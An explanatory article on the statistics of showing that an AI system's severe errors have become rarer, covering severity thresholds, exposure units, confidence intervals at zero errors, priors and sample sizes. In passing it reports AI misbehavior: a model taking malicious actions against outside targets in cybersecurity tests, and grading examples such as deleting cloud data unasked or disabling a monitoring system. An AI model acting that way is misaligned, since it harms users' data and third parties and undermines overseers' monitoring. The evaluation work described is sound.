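# How to show that an AI system's severe errors have become rarer: sample sizes, statistical tests and held-out domains

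## What is a severe error rate, and what does a claimed reduction assert?

A severe error is an output or action of an AI system whose harm passes a threshold fixed in advance. Examples are medical advice that could kill a patient, or a coding agent deleting data it was not asked to touch. The severe error rate is the number of such errors divided by exposure, the amount of use in which they could have happened, counted in a stated unit such as messages, conversations or miles driven. Developers often claim that a new version of a system makes severe errors less often. These claims are based on small counts, so checking them takes more care than comparing two ordinary test scores.

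Suppose a developer runs an old model through 10,000 test conversations and finds 10 severe errors, then runs a new model through 10,000 conversations and finds 3. The old model's severe error rate is 0.1% and the new model's is 0.03%. The rate ratio, which is the new rate divided by the old, is 0.3, a 70% reduction. Whether this shows that the new model is safer, or that the developer's training method works, depends on what the developer counted as severe, where the conversations came from and how much counts of this size vary by chance.

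### Where the severity line goes

Working definitions of severity usually set a cut-off on a scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, grades misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behavior that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 behavior must be part of a broader misaligned plan.

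*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built from questions that general physicians send to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated every plausible action on a nine-point scale that incorporates the World Health Organization's definitions of harm. An error counted as severe only if all three raters judged it severe; otherwise it was classed one tier lower. Under that rule, individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Requiring only two of the three raters to agree could have raised these rates but not lowered them, even with the same model answers. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, so a definition limited to harmful recommendations would have missed most of them.

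Moving the line can create a reduction or erase one. Suppose the errors in the plain case had scores from 0 to 4, distributed like this:

| Scores counted as severe | Old model | New model | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and above | 40 | 41 | no change |
| 3 and above | 10 | 3 | 70% fewer |
| 4 only | 1 | 2 | twice as many |

An analyst who sees these counts before choosing the line can report whichever result is welcome. Writing the threshold down beforehand removes that freedom.

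The problem also shows up in real data. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and measured how quickly each model's errors become rarer as severity rises. Among pairs of models with nearly equal error rates, 38 differed clearly on this measure when Wang used errors scoring 2 or more out of 4. Only 2 pairs did when the cut-off was 3, probably in part because so few errors score that high. Larger models had relatively more severe errors when Wang's procedure picked a cut-off for each model, but relatively fewer when every model had the same cut-off of 1.5.

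Definitions also change between releases. In the system card for GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, OpenAI warned that its severity levels were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. For Astra, it increased the number of misbehavior categories it tracks from 6 to 11. A new model's count and an old model's published count may therefore use different definitions. The solution is to regrade both models under one definition, as OpenAI did with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

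### Exposure and target population

The same test results give several error rates, depending on the unit counted. Suppose each model's 10,000 conversations in the plain case came from 2,500 users and contained 80,000 replies, and the counts of 10 and 3 are the numbers of conversations with at least one severe error.

| Unit of exposure | Old model | New model | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 16 in 80,000 (0.020%) | 12 in 80,000 (0.015%) | 0.75 |
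| Conversation | 10 in 10,000 (0.10%) | 3 in 10,000 (0.03%) | 0.30 |
| User | 8 in 2,500 (0.32%) | 3 in 2,500 (0.12%) | 0.38 |

The new model gives bad replies in fewer conversations, but those conversations contain four bad replies on average, compared with 1.6 for the old model. The reduction is therefore 70% when measured per conversation but 25% when measured per reply. If one bad reply is enough to do the harm, the rate per conversation or per user is more relevant.

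Published figures differ in the same way. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages. These are rates of a kind of conversation, not of errors, but the arithmetic is the same. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the share of incorrect claims falls from 12.7% for o3 to 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, a 65% reduction. The share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim falls from 22.0% to 4.8%, a 78% reduction. Between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, the two reductions are 26% and 44%. The two measures differ in both unit and severity line, so the chart cannot show how much each contributes to the gap between the reductions.

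A rate also depends on the target population, which is the set of inputs the claim covers, weighted by how often they actually occur. For one update of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that responses falling short of its guidelines on mental health became 65% less common in real traffic. On a set of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, the share falling short went from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%. For self-harm, the reduction was instead larger in real traffic (65%) than on the difficult set (61%). OpenAI cautions that error rates on such sets do not represent average traffic, and these figures suggest that relative reductions on them do not reliably carry over to real traffic either.

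Small changes in the inputs can greatly change a severe error rate. In tests reported in the Astra card, the UK AI Security Institute gave the model hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. When the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. A severe error rate for "cybersecurity tasks" would therefore depend almost entirely on how often real instructions rule it out this explicitly.

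### Relative and absolute reductions

The 70% in the plain case is a relative reduction, and the absolute reduction is 7 errors per 10,000 conversations. A fall from 1,000 errors to 300 in 10,000 conversations is also 70%, and so is a fall from 10 to 3 in a million, but the first prevents 10,000 times as many errors per conversation. The total number of errors can also rise despite a lower rate if people use the system more. At a million conversations a day, the old model makes 1,000 severe errors daily and the new one makes 300, but if use then grows fourfold, the new model makes 1,200.

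To compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, sampled a new final turn from each model, and had an automated monitor label the results. The monitor raised 73 flags at severity 3 or above for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135% of tasks) and 34 for Astra (0.063%). The rate ratio is 0.47, a relative reduction of 53%. The absolute reduction is about 7 per 10,000 tasks, almost exactly the same as in the plain case, where the relative reduction was 70%. The monitor still flagged Astra on about one task in 1,600, and its flags can be wrong.

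### Why average accuracy is a poor substitute

Accuracy can rise while severe errors become more common. Suppose an old model answers 2,000 of 10,000 questions wrongly, 3 of them severely, and a new model answers 1,000 wrongly, 10 of them severely. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but the severe error rate more than triples, because accuracy depends almost entirely on the far more common mild mistakes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects to accuracy as a measure for AI agents for this reason, since it gives a badly formatted answer and a deleted production database equal weight.

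Some evidence suggests that mild and severe errors have different causes. Wang had three raters classify 519 answers. Among the mildest errors, 71% were failures to retrieve a fact and none were fabrications. Among the most severe, 14% were retrieval failures and 39% were fabrications. Training that improves a model's recall might therefore raise its accuracy without removing most of its severe errors. Two of Wang's models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, had the same error rate of 58.6% but clearly different severity profiles.

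Successive versions of one product can also improve on one measure and worsen on the other. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on tests of health advice and made slightly fewer factual errors, but OpenAI found that it took severity-3 actions more often in simulated coding work. The company suspects this is partly because the model is more persistent, a trait that also helps an agent finish its work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports a less clear case. Factual error rates fell by roughly 60% on three sets of difficult prompts, while results on a self-harm test became significantly worse. Experiments with real users did not show this worsening, and OpenAI had not yet explained the discrepancy.

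### How far chance moves a small count

Language models are stochastic, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware, the test environment and the evaluation procedure as other sources of variation. A model that made 10 errors in one test could therefore make more or fewer if the test were repeated.

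Two standard models describe that range. The binomial model treats a test as n independent conversations, each with probability p of a severe error. The chance of exactly k errors is C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k conversations out of n. The Poisson model uses only the expected count μ, which is the rate times the exposure, and gives the chance of exactly k errors as e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!. It also works when exposure is measured in units such as hours or miles, which have no natural number of trials. When errors are rare, the two models give nearly the same probabilities. With p = 0.001 and n = 10,000, both give a 12.5% chance of exactly 10 errors.

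In the Poisson model the standard deviation is the square root of the expected count, so it is about 3.2 when 10 errors are expected. An AI system whose true rate is 10 per 10,000 will make between 5 and 16 errors in about 94% of tests of that size. Both models assume that errors occur independently, and the spread is wider if errors cluster.

A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For 10 errors in 10,000 conversations, an exact Poisson calculation gives a 95% interval of 4.8 to 18.4 errors per 10,000. For 3 errors in the same number of conversations, the interval is 0.6 to 8.8.

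The usual formula for error bars fails with so few errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends, for ordinary benchmarks, a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) and an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side. With 3 errors in 10,000 answers, this gives −0.4 to 6.4 per 10,000. The lower end is impossible and the upper end is too low. The formula needs many errors, and even a large set of questions can produce too few when nearly every answer is harmless.

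The exact intervals for the two models overlap, but overlap alone does not show whether the rates differ. That requires a significance test on both counts together, which calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal. Researchers usually call a result significant when that probability is below 5%. But when OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 on simulated ChatGPT traffic, it set the limit at 10% and did not correct for testing many categories. At that limit, up to one in ten categories with no real change would still appear to have changed.

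Power is the probability that a study detects a reduction of a given size if the reduction is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. For rare errors, power depends mainly on the expected number of errors in the study. If the old model is expected to make only ten, the study will usually fail to detect a true halving, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the error rate is unchanged.

### Three claims that one result can seem to support

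The claim that "severe errors fell by 70%" can be about a set of test cases, a population of users or a training method, and each requires more evidence than the one before.

The claim about test cases is that the new model does better on these particular conversations. To support it, a developer has to run both models on the same cases, grade the answers by the same definition, and take enough rollouts (sampled runs of a model on one input) to average out luck in the answers. Where the cases came from does not matter for this claim. Even this claim can fail. If a rerun of the plain case produced 6 errors from each model, the first result would look like luck.

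A claim about the target population carries extra uncertainty because the result depends on which cases happened to be in the test. *New Report*, on evaluation statistics, published in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs wider intervals, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Miller's formulas likewise assume that the questions are a random draw from a larger, unseen population. Prompts that experts wrote to provoke failures come from a different population than users' prompts. The developer needs a random sample of real use, or known weights that adjust the test cases to match their real frequencies.

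OpenAI's 54,218 tasks come closer to this than most tests do, but they came from its own staff and include only those with at least one tool call and a workspace OpenAI could reconstruct. OpenAI therefore presents the result more as a signal about internal risk than as a measure of safety for outside customers. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends stating such conditions openly, by reporting an upper bound on the failure rate together with the assumptions behind it, including how well the simulator and the assumed mix of operating conditions match reality.

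The claim about the method is that the same training would reduce severe errors in other models and subject areas. For this claim, the 10,000 conversations count as a single trial, because the developer applied the method once. Good evidence would come from comparing models that differ only in the method, across several training runs and base models, in domains kept out of training. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differ in everything from pre-training data to the grading of reinforcement learning, so nobody can attribute the 53% to any one change. OpenAI tested Astra against attackers that had supplied no training data, and wrote several evaluations only after training had ended. It describes the results as "some evidence of generalization", but they concern how far one model's behavior extends to new situations. Testing whether the method works on other models would require training another model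 with it.

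## What can be concluded when a test finds no severe errors?

If the new model in the plain case had made no severe errors in its 10,000 conversations, instead of 3, its measured rate would have been zero, but its true rate could still be higher. A model that fails on average once in 20,000 conversations has a 61% chance of getting through 10,000 without failing. A test with no severe errors does provide an upper limit on the rate, and that limit depends on the number of trials.

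### The rule of three

Suppose a test consists of n independent trials, each with the same probability p of a severe error. One trial is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean test is very unlikely, so a clean result is evidence against large values of p. The usual convention is to reject every p that would have given a clean test less than 5% of the time. The largest p that survives is the solution of

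(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 2.996/n, or about 3/n. Zero errors in n independent trials therefore gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate, a result known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Zero severe errors in 2,000 trials is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to 0.15%, or one in 667. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials with no severe errors. Zero errors in 10,000 trials lowers the upper limit to 0.03%, and a system with that rate would make 300,000 severe errors in a billion uses.

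The upper limit rises quickly once errors appear. The 95% limit is about 4.7/n for one error in n trials and 6.3/n for two, so if one error occurs, it takes about 47,000 trials to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. A developer who finds an error will usually try to fix the cause and may then want to restart the count from zero, which is risky because a fix can fail or introduce a new fault. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) discusses an older calculation by Littlewood and Wright that still counts the failure and assumes the fix changed nothing. In the paper's example, software must handle 4,602 demands (occasions on which it has to act) without failure to support a 99% chance of handling the next 46 correctly. If one failure occurs, the total rises to 9,229.

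For the limit to apply to a target population, the trials must also resemble real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states this condition strictly, requiring that the probability of drawing a given test case equal the probability of meeting it in operation. Independence matters too, because thirty near-copies of one prompt provide much less information than thirty different prompts.

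### Intervals at zero errors

The usual error bar, already unreliable at 3 errors, is useless when a test finds none. Its standard error is calculated from the observed rate, so at zero errors the interval runs from 0 to 0, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, has the same defect, because resampling results that contain no errors cannot produce any. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, finds that AI developers who show error bars mostly plot one standard error on either side, which covers the true value only about 68% of the time. Arawjo recommends making such bars roughly twice as wide, but a bar of zero width would still have zero width after doubling.

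Several other methods give usable answers. For zero errors in 2,000 trials, their 95% ranges are:

| Method | Range for the error rate | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate ± 1.96 standard errors | 0 to 0 | two-sided |
| Rule of three | up to 0.150% | one-sided |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 0.184% | two-sided |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.192% | two-sided |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | up to 0.150% | one-sided |
| Bayesian, uniform prior, equal tails | 0.001% to 0.184% | two-sided |
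| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | up to 0.096% | one-sided |

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval contains every rate that an exact binomial test would not reject, allowing a 2.5% chance of error on each side. With zero errors, its upper end solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, which gives about 3.7/n. Its lower end is 0, so the 2.5% for that side is unused and the upper end is in effect a one-sided 97.5% limit. The rule of three gives a lower figure, 3/n, because it is a one-sided 95% limit. A report that gives an upper limit should therefore state whether it is one-sided.

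The Wilson interval computes the standard error from each candidate error rate instead of the observed one, so its width does not shrink to zero when a test finds no errors. Its upper end is then z²/(n + z²), or about 3.8/n with z = 1.96. A one-sided Wilson limit uses z = 1.645 and gives about 2.7/n. This is slightly too low, since a model with that error rate would make no errors in 6.7% of such tests, not 5%.

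The equal-tailed Bayesian interval has a lower end above zero even though no error occurred, because it cuts off 2.5% of the probability at each end and its prior gives no weight to a rate of exactly zero. The one-sided version is easier to interpret when a test finds no errors.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, generated 200 artificial datasets per rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. The usual 95% interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and so assumes a large sample, did so only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95%, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend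 Wilson or Bayesian intervals. There is still a case for Clopper–Pearson in a safety claim, because it is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, whereas the simulation measured only how often intervals did so on average over many rates.

The simulation understates the problem for severe errors, because few of its true rates were close to zero. Suppose a model's true rate is 1 in 2,000 and the test has 2,000 conversations. No error occurs in 37% of such tests, and the usual interval then contains only zero and misses the true rate. The interval therefore includes the true rate in only about 63% of tests, even though the sample is twenty times larger than the largest in the simulation. Bowyer and colleagues' warning is about tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, but for rare errors it also applies to much larger ones.

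### How much depends on the prior

A Bayesian analysis assigns the unknown rate p a probability distribution. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which expresses belief before the test, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed result to get the posterior distribution. For a test of n trials with no severe errors, that probability is (1 − p)ⁿ. A uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives a posterior density of (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that the rate exceeds some value b is then (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹. The rule of three uses the same formula with n in place of n + 1, so the Bayesian upper limit is almost identical to the rule-of-three limit.

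The Jeffreys prior, another common default, has a density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. After n trials with no severe errors, it gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.9/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 19,200 clean trials, 36% fewer than the 30,000 needed with the uniform prior, even though analysts use both priors to express a lack of prior knowledge.

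The choice of prior has its largest effect when a test finds no errors, and the effect shrinks as errors accumulate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how many miles self-driving cars must cover to support various claims about their rate of fatalities. The Jeffreys prior required 18% fewer miles than the uniform prior when the record contained one fatality, but only 1% fewer when it contained 43.

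Even the uniform prior, which gives the figure of 4,602 clean demands, contains more assumptions than it seems to. Salako and Muhammad kept only the probability it gives to each of three ranges of failure rate, then used the least favorable prior that agreed with those probabilities. Supporting the same claim then took between 39,000 and 47,000 clean demands, depending on where they divided the ranges. An assessor who uses the uniform prior therefore avoids roughly nine-tenths of the testing by assuming a particular distribution within each range, often without evidence for it.

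### The argument from life-critical software

A clean record also says less about the future than people tend to expect. With a uniform prior, the probability that the next m trials will be clean after n clean ones is the average of (1 − p)ᵐ over the posterior distribution:

∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If m equals n, this is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), barely more than one half. After 10,000 clean conversations, the chance that the next 10,000 are also clean is about 50%, and the chance that the next million are clean is about 1%. The Jeffreys prior gives about 71% instead of 50%, which is more encouraging but still far from assurance.

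*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the version of this result for systems that run continuously. With a flat prior on the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running another t hours without failure. Civil aviation required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for certain systems. An assessor with no other evidence would need to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds that the next billion hours would also be free of failure.

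They chose the flat prior because, when there are no failures, a more common way of representing ignorance gives a posterior that has infinite total probability and cannot be used for prediction. They conceded that the flat prior was unrealistic, so they also considered an assessor with real prior beliefs. Suppose this assessor wants to be 50% confident that a system will run for a million hours without failing, after watching it do so for a thousand. In one of their solutions, the assessor must have been 46% confident before the test began. The test added only four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence came from the prior.

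The same year, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion without priors in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years. By the rule of three, a test with no failures would have to last three times as long to support the requirement with 95% confidence.

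Language models are easier to test than flight-control software in one respect, because a developer can run many conversations at once and faster than users would produce them. Butler and Finelli allowed for such cases. They calculated that a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, could meet their requirement with an expected 16 days of testing, but added that checking an output often takes longer than producing it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their own argument 20 years on, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They wrote that the main doubts were therefore now whether the test environment was realistic and whether the procedure for judging outputs could be trusted.

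The scale of use also affects how much testing is enough. Testing thirty thousand conversations may be feasible, and finding no severe errors in them may be enough for a tool with a few thousand users. For a chatbot that handles a billion messages a day, one severe error per billion messages means one a day, and confirming a rate that low would take about three billion trials with no severe errors.

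### When a stronger prior is justified

The main reply to this argument is that testing is rarely the only evidence. If engineers have good reason to expect a system to be very safe, a shorter clean test can be enough. Zhao and colleagues worked this out for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND Corporation study had calculated, in effect by the rule of three, that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe.

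Suppose instead that, before any road testing, engineers are 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the least favorable prior consistent with such a partial belief. That prior puts the remaining 10% on a rate just above the human one, where clean miles do least to rule it out. The odds in favor of the claim start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each clean mile raises the odds very slightly, and they reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the engineers are only 10% confident, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the car needs 476 million clean miles, more than RAND's figure.

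Under a strong prior, a fatality adds more to the required test mileage, because a car as safe as the engineers hoped would almost never have caused one. After one fatality, supporting a claim of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles takes 1.15 billion miles under the uniform prior and 3.88 billion under the 90% prior. In this analysis, the prior also means that no amount of fatality-free driving can support a claim that the car is safer than the engineers' original goal.

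The reply therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out after long use to be as safe as expected. Their prior confidence comes mainly from simpler safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They do not assume that anyone can prove a machine-learning system correct.

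Littlewood and Strigini had already doubted that evidence of this kind would be strong enough. There is no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so it is unclear which past systems should count. The record is also usually short. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous uses, a uniform prior gives it an 11 in 12 (92%) chance of succeeding next time, and even that assumes the ten cases were similar. In their 2011 review, they added that good engineering practice is evidence that software may contain no faults, but does not directly show that the failure rate is below a particular number.

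That distinction makes the reply harder to apply to language models. A model that samples its words at random can produce almost any text with some small probability, so it is hard to argue that a severe error is impossible. The argument is more promising for mechanisms outside the model. If a permission system prevents a coding agent from deleting files, engineers can verify that system separately, and the claim that the agent won't delete files no longer rests on its behavior alone. British nuclear regulators took a similar approach. Their guidance, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, told assessors never to assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. Plants that needed a lower probability had to achieve it with separate, redundant mechanisms.

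A developer may also want to count an old model's clean record as evidence for a new one. Zhao and colleagues considered an updated car whose previous version had driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to support the claim that it was as safe as human drivers. If engineers are certain that the update made the car no less safe, the new version needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million fatality-free miles. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did. Retraining a language model can change its behavior in ways the developer did not intend, so the developer would need evidence to claim even 80% confidence that the new model is no less safe.

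Where such evidence is missing, a developer can release the system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a method by Bishop and colleagues for deploying self-driving cars gradually. The developer limits early use so that an unexpectedly high failure rate does little damage, and each period of safe operation supports a somewhat larger release. The paper also finds that if a log records failures but not their type, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to make cautious assumptions.

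### Two models that both score zero

When two models each pass the same test without a severe error, the result cannot show which one is safer. Suppose the old model's true rate of severe errors is 1 in 2,000 and the new model's is 1 in 20,000, and each goes through 2,000 independent trials. The probability that neither model makes a severe error is (1 − 1/2,000)²⁰⁰⁰ × (1 − 1/20,000)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 33%. That probability would be exactly the same if the two rates were swapped, so the result gives no reason to think either model is safer.

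When neither model makes a severe error, unequal test sizes can make the new model look safer. If the old model had no errors in 2,000 trials and the new model had none in 20,000, the 95% upper limits on their error rates are 0.15% and 0.015%. The new model's limit is ten times lower only because its developer ran ten times as many trials. A Bayesian comparison with separate uniform priors would give a 91% probability that the new model has the lower rate. With equal test sizes it would give 50%, so the 91% comes entirely from the priors and the difference in test size.

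In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) tested whether fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing made insecure code rarer. Two thousand rollouts each of the original and fine-tuned models typically produced no failures. They needed a few hundred thousand rollouts in total before the 95% intervals no longer overlapped and they could conclude that fine-tuning had reduced the failure rate. They also propose a method that takes less compute, which first makes the failures artificially common. They cite a published study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini had no failures of a particular kind in 2,800 rollouts, which is still consistent with a failure rate of about 0.11%.

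## How many cases are needed to show that the rate has fallen?

A developer can tell two models' error rates apart only after at least one model has made errors, and a handful is rarely enough. In the simple case, the old model made 10 errors and the new model made 3. If both models had the same error rate, chance would split 13 errors at least this unevenly about 9% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true 70% reduction from this starting rate, the developer would have needed about 21,000 conversations per model.

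### The exact conditional test

The 9% comes from the exact conditional test, which takes the total number of errors as given and looks only at how they divide between the models. Let the old model have error rate λ₀ and exposure N₀, and the new model λ₁ and N₁. If both counts follow the Poisson model, then each error in the combined total comes from the new model with probability

π = λ₁N₁ / (λ₀N₀ + λ₁N₁).

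With equal exposure, this simplifies to π = R/(1 + R), where R is the rate ratio. If nothing has changed, R is 1 and π is one half, so each error is equally likely to come from either model. The analyst doesn't need to know how common errors are, because π depends only on the ratio of the two rates.

Thirteen coin tosses have 2¹³ = 8,192 equally likely outcomes. The new model gets no errors in 1 of them, one error in 13, two in 78 and three in 286. That makes 378 outcomes with three errors or fewer, a probability of 4.6%. A two-sided test also counts equally uneven splits in the other direction, which doubles the figure to 9.2%.

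A developer who tested only for a reduction might report the 4.6% as significant. That means accepting a false claim of improvement in 5% of tests, twice as many as the two-sided test allows. The new model could also have been worse, and the developer would presumably have wanted to know. For these reasons, analysts who test in one direction often set the limit at 2.5%, and the plain case's 4.6% is above that.

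The same arithmetic gives the weakest results that are significant at the two-sided 5% level when both models have equal exposure:

| New model's errors | Old model's errors needed | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.049 |

If one model makes five severe errors and the other makes none, the p-value is 0.063. If the two models make fewer than six severe errors between them, no result can be significant at the 5% level, however many conversations the developer ran.

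Inverting the test gives a confidence interval for the rate ratio, R. The new model made 3 of the 13 errors, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for that share, π, runs from 5.0% to 53.8%. Converting each end with R = π/(1 − π) gives a rate ratio between about 0.05 and 1.17. The plain case is therefore compatible with anything from a 95% reduction to a 17% increase.

The exact test is usually stricter than its stated 5% level because errors come in whole numbers, which makes the p-value move in jumps. With 13 errors in total, the least uneven split that is significant is 11–2, and chance produces a split at least that uneven only 2.2% of the time. Two less strict methods are the mid-p value, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, and the ordinary normal approximation. They give p-values of 0.057 and 0.052 in the plain case, so neither makes the result significant.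 In a closer case the choice of method could decide the outcome, so the analyst should choose before seeing the counts. There is a good argument for using the exact test for a safety claim, since its false positive rate cannot exceed the stated 5% if errors are independent.

### Sample sizes for a planned test

If the true rates really were 0.1% and 0.03%, a test with 10,000 conversations per model would give a significant result only about 40% of the time. A developer can find this out before running anything. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* gives the standard formula for comparing two proportions. It was written for accuracy scores but applies equally to error rates. With p₀ for the old rate, p₁ for the new rate and p̄ for their average, the number of cases needed for each model is

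n = [z_α/2 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)².

The first square root measures how much the difference between the two measured rates would vary if the true rates were equal, and the second measures how much it would vary if the true rates differed as assumed. The constant z_α/2 is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. The denominator is the square of the difference the developer hopes to detect. When Sabr Research simulated 40,000 comparisons at a sample size chosen for 80% power, 80.2% detected the difference.

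For rare errors, 1 − p is almost exactly 1, and the formula reduces to

n ≈ 7.85 × (1 + R) / (p₀ (1 − R)²).

To detect a halving from 1 in 1,000, p₀ is 0.001 and R is 0.5, so n is 7.85 × 1.5 / (0.001 × 0.25), or about 47,000 cases per model. The full formula gives these figures for 80% power:

| True reduction | From 1 in 100 | From 1 in 1,000 | From 1 in 10,000 | Errors expected, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
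| 30% | 14,700 | 148,000 | 1,480,000 | about 250 |
| 50% | 4,700 | 47,000 | 471,000 | about 71 |
| 70% | 2,100 | 20,800 | 208,000 | about 27 |
| 90% | 1,060 | 10,700 | 107,000 | about 12 |

These are minimum sizes, calculated with a normal approximation and assuming independent cases and perfect grading. With 47,000 cases per model, the exact test has about 77% power to detect the halving, and reaching 80% takes roughly 50,000. Win-Vector Blog's *Sample size and power for rare events* (2013) recommends planning with a quick formula and settling the final design with an exact binomial calculation. In its example of an event with a 4% probability, the formula gave 6,740 cases and the exact calculation gave 6,848.

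Ordinary benchmarks are far smaller than the sample sizes in the table. Miller calculated that a benchmark needs about 969 questions to detect a three-percentage-point difference in accuracy, and suggested that new ones contain at least 1,000. A model with a severe error rate of 1 in 1,000 would make about one severe error in 1,000 questions. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has 14,042 questions. With a test of that size and a starting rate of 1 in 1,000, a developer could reliably detect only reductions of about 80% or more.

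### Why errors matter more than cases

The last column of the table is nearly the same whatever the starting rate. Detecting a halving takes about 71 errors in total, whether they come from 9,400 cases or 940,000. For rare errors, the uncertainty in a rate ratio depends almost entirely on the two error counts. The standard error of its natural logarithm is approximately

√(1/x₀ + 1/x₁),

where x₀ and x₁ are the old and new models' errors. The number of cases doesn't appear. A result of 10 against 3 in a million conversations each would have the same p-value, and the same interval from 0.05 to 1.17, as 10 against 3 in 10,000. The extra conversations would show that both rates are very low, but they would add nothing about which is lower. With 100 errors against 30, the interval narrows to about 0.20 to 0.45.

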